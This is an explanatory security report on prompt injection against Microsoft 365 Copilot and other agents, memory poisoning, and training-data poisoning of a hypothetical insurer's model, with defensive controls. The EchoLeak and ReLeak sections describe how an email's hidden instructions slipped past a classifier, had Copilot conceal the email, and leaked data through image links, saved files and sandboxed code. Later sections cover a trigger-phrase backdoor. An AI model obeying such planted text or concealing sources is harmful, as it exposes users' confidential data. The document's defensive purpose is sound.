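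The rule's effect is less clear when Alice asks a question for herself. She is then the only person who will see the answer, but the model's input may still include an outsider's email. If the system doesn't count the email's sender as a participant, the model can read Alice's confidential files alongside an instruction hidden in the email. If the system does count the sender, the assistant can hardly use internal files in any answer that draws on outside email. Two sets of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, involved this situation.

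### EchoLeak, 2025

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, its search could retrieve that email along with internal files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack then bypassed successive safeguards.

The first safeguard was a classifier that looked for injected instructions. The email's author wrote the instructions as an ordinary business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let them through. The outsider's text then entered the same input as the company's private files. The instructions also had Copilot leave the email out of its answer, so the employee wouldn't see the source of the strange behaviour.

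To get the data out of Copilot's answer, the attack had the model put confidential details into the web address of an image. A filter was supposed to remove outside links from answers, but it didn't recognise one way of writing them. The employee's browser then loaded the image without a click.

Microsoft had also restricted the browser to loading images from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched web pages on request. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server with the confidential details in the web address. This is much like the LMDeploy flaw, in which a trusted server fetched any address an outsider supplied.

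Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public on 11 June, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral mention later changes that strip certain links and images from outside content. They also mention reports of options to keep outside messages away from Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

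The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. In that attack, the research agent itself visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and network could have missed the theft.

### ReLeak, 2026

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data from Copilot with an email. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. As in EchoLeak, the text entered through an email that the employee never needed to open, but the data left in different ways. Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of the three attacks. The table combines the details of EchoLeak with those that *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives for ReLeak.

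| Flaw | What carried the data | What contacted the attacker's server | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An image address in Copilot's answer | A Teams service | May 2025 |
| ReLeak, images | An image address in Copilot's answer | Microsoft's Bing service | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | A link in an Office or PDF file that Copilot saved | Microsoft's background processing of the file | 11 November 2026 |
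| ReLeak, code | Python code that Copilot ran | The code itself | 17 September 2026 |

The first ReLeak attack is nearly the same as EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. In the second, the data left only later, when another Microsoft program processed the saved file. In the third, Copilot ran code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) points out that this block on outgoing traffic failed even though Microsoft had documented it.

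Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft therefore took 87 to 109 days to fix the image flaw, although it was the one most like a flaw Microsoft had already fixed. The code flaw, which Microsoft rated critical, took 28 to 50 days to fix. Microsoft again made all the fixes on its own servers, and Cato knows of no real attacks.

Cato sells AI security products, but the table supports its conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft blocked one route for leaking data in 2025, and researchers found three others in 2026, two of them through features that write files and run code. Each new feature of this kind adds another possible route, and outside emails still go into the same input as private files.

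Attackers can also get in through a link. In June 2026, the security firm Varonis described SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that one click could expose emails, files and login codes from Copilot's search. The link led to a real Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious websites were unlikely to catch it, according to *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026).

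### Making injection less likely to work

One kind of defence is meant to make the model ignore injected instructions. Developers train it to favour the operator's instructions over anything in retrieved text, mark which parts of the input come from outside, or run a classifier that blocks suspicious text. These methods are easy to add because they don't require changes to the rest of the assistant.

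Defenses against indirect prompt injection can work very well in tests. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) marked outside text in the model's input, for example by changing how it was written. This cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on the model's performance on normal tasks.

But such tests usually use attacks fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against injection and related attacks, including spotlighting. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original tests of most of these defences, but the adapted attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

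Even a true rate of 2% would be too high for some uses, because an attacker can keep sending emails until one works. Output filters can also miss leaked information. In the case of Alice and Bob, a filter that searches for the revenue figure won't find it in "7 May".

These defences are still worth having against careless attackers. The NCSC advises reducing both the risk and the damage rather than hoping for a complete fix. The official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

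### Limiting what outside text can trigger

Another kind of defence limits what can happen after an injection fools the model. The best-known design is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). Suppose an employee at the insurer asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice attached to a ticket.

1. One model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: open the ticket, find the amount and the account number, and make the payment.
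2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the ticket and fills in the amount and account number.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks fixed rules before each action.

A hidden instruction in the ticket can't add a step, such as sending the policyholder's bank details to a stranger, because the first model finished the program before anyone opened the ticket. The ticket can still supply a false account number, so the software also tracks the source of each value. A rule could block payment to any account number that came from an outsider's text unless the insurer already had it on file.

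The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Tasks are hardest for this design when the next step depends on what the outside text asks for. For example, CaMeL can't turn "Do whatever the customer requests in this email" into a fixed program before the email is read. Much of the insurer's support work is like that, so its completion rate could fall by well over seven percentage points.

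The 77% and 2% figures measure different things, so they don't show directly which defence is better. CaMeL's guarantee holds however an injection is worded, but only for what the rules cover. For example, an injection can still make a summary misleading if nobody has written a rule about summaries.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that CaMeL wouldn't stop Bob, because Alice asked for a reply to his email, so looking up what he mentions is a reasonable part of the program, and because steganography can defeat the rules. The second point seems to depend on how the rules work. A rule that searches the draft for the revenue figure would miss "7 May". But if the software gives the whole draft the access restrictions of every document used to write it, the date is restricted too, however ordinary it looks, and the software can refuse to send it to Bob. Such a rule would also block many harmless replies.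 Checking all participants before retrieval has much the same drawback, but it is simpler because nobody has to track what the model did with the secret.

For EchoLeak and ReLeak, the relevant rule would cover outgoing requests. Once an answer depends on both an outside email and a private file, no program should load an image, save a working link or contact a server because of that answer without the user's approval. The rule would have to apply to every program that later handles the output, including Bing and the one that processes saved files. Applying it is much easier for Microsoft, which owns all of those programs, than for a company that assembles its pipeline from other people's software.

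### Injections that stay in memory

In the attacks described so far, the injected text had to be in the model's input when the attack happened. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, such as a user's preferences or how to do a recurring job. If an outsider's text gets into those notes, the agent may read it again a week later, even if someone has deleted the original email.

Suppose a repair firm sends the insurer an invoice containing a hidden instruction, and the claims agent saves a note that this firm's invoices don't need a second check. Every later session that loads the note starts with the attacker's instruction in place. One note could be enough, and it could take effect in the next session, whereas planting a backdoor through training data usually takes many tickets and a training run. Restoring last week's snapshot of the model wouldn't remove the note, because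 it isn't stored in the weights.

The OpenClaw experiments described earlier show that notes can make an agent much less safe while its weights stay the same. No attacker wrote those notes, so the experiments don't show how easily an attacker could plant such notes.

Attackers can also target the memory of commercial products. In August 2026, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the attack combined malicious web addresses with poisoning of the assistant's persistent memory, and Microsoft fixed the flaws on its servers.

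An agent's memory can also undo the defences that track where text came from. A sentence in a stranger's email is identifiable as outside text when it arrives, but once the agent has rewritten it as a note, it looks like the agent's own knowledge. The insurer should store the source with each note and treat a note based on a customer's email as outside text in every later session. It should also apply to each note the access restrictions of any document used to write it. Otherwise, an agent could learn Alice's revenue figure on Monday and use it in a reply to Bob on Tuesday.

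Notes have one advantage over weights because people can read and delete them. If the insurer recorded where each note came from, it can delete every note that came from a malicious email once it finds the email. Otherwise, somebody would have to read through the agent's memory and judge each note by its wording, and "this firm's invoices don't need a second check" looks like something an employee might have told the agent.

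## How a breach reaches the training data and which controls stop it

Unlike a malicious note read by an agent, a malicious training record keeps affecting a model that has already trained on it, even after somebody deletes the record. An intruder who gets into the insurer's pipeline for two days can therefore leave behind a change that lasts for months. Private tickets can also leave the pipeline inside a model file that nobody thinks of as customer data.

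### From a stolen key to new weights

Suppose a thief gets hold of the virtual key that the insurer's customer assistant uses at the gateway.

1. On Thursday, he uses the key to send the gateway 50 invented conversations. Models don't remember earlier requests, so a program normally sends the whole conversation each time, including the assistant's previous replies. The thief can therefore write both sides. In each conversation, a customer mentions a "Thornbury valve" and the assistant confirms that the policy covers slow leaks.
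2. The gateway logs these as ordinary customer conversations, because they arrived with the assistant's key.
3. On Friday morning, staff notice the odd traffic and revoke the key.
4. On Friday night, the export job copies the week's logs to the training store. It uses its own key, which still works.
5. On Saturday the model trains on the 50 conversations, and on Monday the model server loads the result.

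Revoking the key stopped the thief from sending more conversations, but anyone can type "Thornbury valve" into the assistant without it. If the insurer's model responded to poisoned records as Llama did in Souly and colleagues' experiments, 50 of them among 40,000 would make the attack succeed about 86% of the time. Subtler behaviours have taken hundreds or thousands of poisoned records to implant.

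With the password to the gateway's database, the thief could edit the logs of real conversations. The poisoned records would then belong to 50 different policyholders, so a cap on records per policy wouldn't exclude them.

Only part of this path has happened in a known attack.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stealing a gateway's keys | Real attacks, including the LiteLLM compromises |
| Writing to a gateway's database | A real attack, in which the intruders added a login key for themselves |
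| Getting false logs into a training store | None from attacks or experiments; it follows from how the insurer's export job works |
| Planting a backdoor with a few dozen records | Experiments |
| The backdoor surviving later training | Experiments, with very mixed results |

The intruders in the real attacks wanted keys and computing power, which they could use or sell at once. An attacker gains from poisoning a model only by exploiting what it later does, for example by submitting false claims. That is a good reason to think attackers rarely go all the way from a breach to a poisoned model. But a firm that replaces its keys after a break-in and never checks its training data would be unlikely to discover the poisoning.

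### From private tickets to a forgotten copy

Data can also leak out through the model. The ticket system has a login, access rules and a security team, but on Saturday some of its data goes into an adapter. An adapter that covers 200 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 8 contains about 13 million numbers and takes up 26 megabytes, so an engineer who wants to compare two versions can easily copy it to a test server. If that server has no login, like many of the exposed Ollama servers, a stranger can enter the opening of a typical staff email and see how the model continues it.

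Firms train on customer conversations, and attackers find open servers. On one compromised Ray cluster, attackers could reach an archive of a company's models and datasets. The evidence for the last step, extracting private records from the weights, comes from experiments such as the one with Enron's phone numbers, in which the attacker already had the exact words before each number.

A copy outside the gateway is also easier to attack because nobody limits or logs the questions put to it. A thief who has the model file can also read every token's probability and compare the model with its public base. If a customer has her ticket deleted, the copy doesn't change. Test copies therefore need the same protection as the tickets, just as official snapshots do. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, similarly says that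 the outputs of AI systems should generally have the same classification as their input data.

Each path can make the other easier. Cui and colleagues needed a model's gradients to find triggers that survived retraining, and an attacker could compute those gradients from a stolen snapshot. The attacker could also test poisoned records on the snapshot before submitting any.

### The chance that something fails

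Suppose the pipeline has 12 trust boundaries and each has a 3% chance of failing in a given year. The 3% is invented, but it shows how quickly small risks add up. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.03)¹² = 1 − 0.694 = 0.306

or about 31%. A failure isn't yet a harmful path, though. A leaked key may expire before anyone tries it, or open nothing but published help articles. If an attacker needs three particular boundaries to fail in the same year, the chance is 0.03³, or about one in 37,000.

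Shared credentials make that last figure far too low. Suppose one administrator key opens all 12 boundaries, and there is a 1% chance that somebody steals it. Each boundary also has about a 2% risk of failing for other reasons, so each still fails 3% of the time.

| Event within a year | Independent failures | One shared key |
|---|---|---|
| At least one boundary fails | 30.6% | 22.5% |
| Three particular boundaries fail | 0.0027% | 1.0% |
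| All 12 fail | Practically zero | 1.0% |

The shared key makes the three-boundary path about 370 times as likely. It also makes a year without any failure more likely, because some of the failures now happen together. A risk assessment that scores each boundary separately would not show either change, because each boundary scores 3% with or without the shared key.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a draft outline from the US standards agency, suggests giving training pipelines, model servers and monitoring programs their own identities instead of shared ones. This removes the most obvious weakness these components share. Others remain, such as a library that runs in several components or an engineer whose laptop can log in to all of them. Even with separate identities, an intruder who has passed one boundary can study the next from inside.

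The insurer can't make every boundary safe, so it should put its best controls on the training store and the model registry. Nearly every route from outside text to the weights goes through the training store, and nearly every route from the weights to customers goes through the registry.

### Signed training records

NSA recommends keeping a signed, append-only ledger of training data. People can add entries to such a ledger, but they can't change old ones without leaving evidence. A common way to build one is to compute a hash for each entry from the record and the previous entry's hash:

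hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

If an intruder alters ticket 500, its hash and every later hash change, so the last hash no longer matches the copy the insurer signed. NSA recommends that the training program check the database at the start of each run and stop for a full audit if the check fails. Anyone who corrects a record adds a new version and signs it.

This protects records from the moment they enter the ledger, but it would not have stopped the Thornbury valve attack, because the 50 conversations were already false when they arrived. The insurer could have the assistant sign each conversation with a key that the gateway doesn't hold, and have the export job reject anything unsigned. The export job would then reject conversations from a thief who had only the gateway key. A customer's poisoned email would still get through with a valid signature, much as LiteLLM's malicious October release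 did.

The NSA doesn't report how often such ledgers have stopped an attack. The case for them depends on the mathematics of hashes, which is very reliable, and on the insurer keeping its signing keys safe, which is less reliable. A ledger for 40,000 tickets a week needs negligible computing power.

The bigger difficulty is that customers can demand deletion, but entries in an append-only ledger can't be deleted. NSA accepts that old material may have to be deleted, but doesn't say how to do this with such a ledger. One solution is to keep only hashes in the ledger and store the tickets separately. The insurer should add a random number to each ticket before hashing it and delete that number along with the ticket. Otherwise, someone could guess a deleted ticket's contents and confirm the guess by comparing its hash with the one in the ledger.

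### Waiting before training

The Friday export has the same weakness that NSA describes in Wikipedia's twice-monthly snapshots of its articles. Because the dates are known, someone can insert false text shortly before a snapshot, when editors may not notice it in time. According to an analysis NSA cites, an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. NSA suggests copying articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

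The insurer could do something similar by holding every record for two weeks before training on it. In the example, staff discovered the theft on Friday morning, so even a one-day wait would have given them time to remove the 50 conversations. Staff could have found those conversations only if the logs recorded which key sent each request.

The hold needs to last longer than it takes to discover a stolen key after the thief first uses it. Discovery took 11 days in the October attack on LiteLLM, so a two-week hold would have been just long enough, though one case is weak evidence for choosing a length. A hold also doesn't stop poisoned data that nobody ever notices, and NSA acknowledges that reviewers have more trouble with subtle edits that look valid.

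### Separate rights and signed models

OWASP advises splitting the rights to write, review and deploy anything that shapes an AI agent's behaviour among different people. At the insurer, the account that writes to the training store shouldn't be able to choose which snapshot the server loads, so that an attacker who steals that account can't use it to release their own model.

But the attacker may not need to release a model himself, because the weekly schedule will release one trained on his records anyway. The separation is much more useful if the person who approves a release also sees what changed in the data, such as how many records came from each key and which phrases suddenly became common. Two approvals also need to come from two different people, which LiteLLM's release system failed to ensure.

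Signing the model protects the next step. OWASP recommends recording a fingerprint of the weights straight after training and checking the weights against it before deployment. The insurer could sign that fingerprint and have the model server refuse any file that doesn't match. OWASP points out that a model also needs other files, such as its vocabulary, settings and program code, and that a change to any of them could be malicious. The signature therefore has to cover those files too.

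An intruder who can write only to the registry then can't replace the weights with his own. He could still restore an old, validly signed snapshot with a known fault, unless the server also checks the version number. Signing doesn't protect against poisoned data, because the insurer itself would sign the poisoned model.

### Tests that stay the same

The NSA says a firm must verify its model each time new data or user feedback goes in. In its outline, NIST likewise expects firms not to deploy a model that misses their own quality targets. For the insurer, this means running the same tests every Sunday, with pass marks that nobody can lower that day.

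Fixed tests are good at catching broad changes, such as a loss of refusals or a slow drift towards flattery, if the comparison goes back several months. They would almost certainly miss the Thornbury valve, because no tester would think of typing it. They also miss any broad change that none of them measures, as happened with GPT-4o.

The insurer's own pipeline could invalidate the tests. If Sunday's questions go through the gateway, the logs will contain them, and the next export will copy them into the training store. The model would then learn the test answers and score well even if something else had gone wrong. NSA advises keeping training and evaluation data separate, which here means tagging every test conversation so that the export job skips it.

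The insurer shouldn't rely on NSA's rule of thumb that a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to come from a natural change in the data, and an abrupt one from an attack. An attacker can spread his records over many weeks, and in several experiments a backdoor barely changed a model's ordinary scores.

### Going back to a known version

OWASP recommends deployment tools that can restore an earlier version of a model. This has worked on a very large scale. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. But a company that retrains every week also has to know which earlier version was unaffected by the breach.

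For each snapshot, the insurer should log the hash of every training record, the base model, the adapter it started from, the software versions and the settings. If staff later identify the 50 false conversations, they can search the logs to find which snapshots used them. The insurer can then return to the last snapshot before the first of these, remove the false conversations from the training data and repeat the training from that point.

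This gets much harder when nobody knows when the thief started. LiteLLM's master key leaked 136 days before the attacker first used it. Without usage logs, a firm in that position would have to suspect everything since the leak. For the insurer, that would be 19 weekly releases and about 760,000 tickets. If each week's training takes six hours, repeating 19 weeks takes almost five days. The new version also needs the full set of tests, because small differences in hardware and random starting points mean the repeated runs won't produce exactly the same models.

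To respect deletion requests, the insurer could keep the lists of hashes for years but the snapshots for only a few months, and replace any snapshot that contains a deleted ticket. If it needed an older version of the model, it could retrain one from the tickets that remain.

### What slower updates cost

The newest tickets in the insurer's training data are now two or three days old when a version goes live. With a two-week hold, they would be about 17 days old. If the insurer also released versions every four weeks instead of weekly, the tickets would be more than six weeks old by the time the next version arrived. The NSA warns that models lose accuracy as the data around them changes, and says the right update interval depends on the use.

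The insurer could retrain every four weeks instead of weekly without losing much. Prices, product changes and the Moorfield boiler recall can reach the assistant through retrieval on the same day, and what it learns from the tickets, such as how to phrase a refusal, changes slowly. Staff would have weeks instead of a weekend for their checks, and an attacker would get 13 chances a year to test the filters instead of 52.

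Slower releases also have a security drawback. Each release would contain about 160,000 new tickets, making a fault harder to trace, and a bad version would stay in service longer if nobody noticed it. Deletion requests and urgent repairs would also need a faster route. Still, a two-week hold and a monthly release seem worthwhile for an insurer, though they would not work for Cursor, which needs fresh user reactions.

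### What the official guidance asks for

The NSA guidance does not require any of these controls. In its 22 May 2025 announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA only encourages federal agencies, defence firms and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that adding more clean data would do little against backdoors. Five months earlier, NSA had suggested adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples, if there are only a few, so that the model forgets them.

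NIST's work is closer to a checklist, but most of it is unfinished. The January outline covers predictive models, not language models, but one of its two examples closely resembles the insurer's situation. In that example, a hiring tool reads applicants' CVs, and the company updates it after interviews and hires. The proposed controls include records of where data came from, restrictions on who may make changes, and automatic responses when an integrity check fails.

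NIST plans a separate volume on adapting language models and intends to finish the whole series in 2027. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, still offered only the January outline for download on 20 October 2026. (The project's name changed that day because an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

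The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks and defences by Hamin and colleagues (2026), is open for comment until 18 December 2026. NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on AI agents. There is less guidance on what to do after a breach, so a firm that discovers poisoned weights today has to write most of its own plan. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the agency's incident-response guidelines as future work.

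### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has binding rules on feedback loops and poisoning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15, as adopted in 2024, developers of systems that keep learning in use must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. The article doesn't require particular methods, such as a signed ledger or a waiting period.

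These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The passage on this exemption doesn't specify whether weekly retraining counts as a significant change.

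The insurer's assistant probably isn't high-risk, because it answers questions about burst pipes, and the 2024 list covers insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for people's life and health cover. A health insurer that retrained its pricing model on recent claims would have to comply with the high-risk rules.

Data-protection law already applies to the insurer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the clause that keeps EU data-protection law in force alongside the Act. So the postponement gives the insurer no extra time to deal with a customer's deletion request, or with a copy of her ticket in an adapter on a test server.
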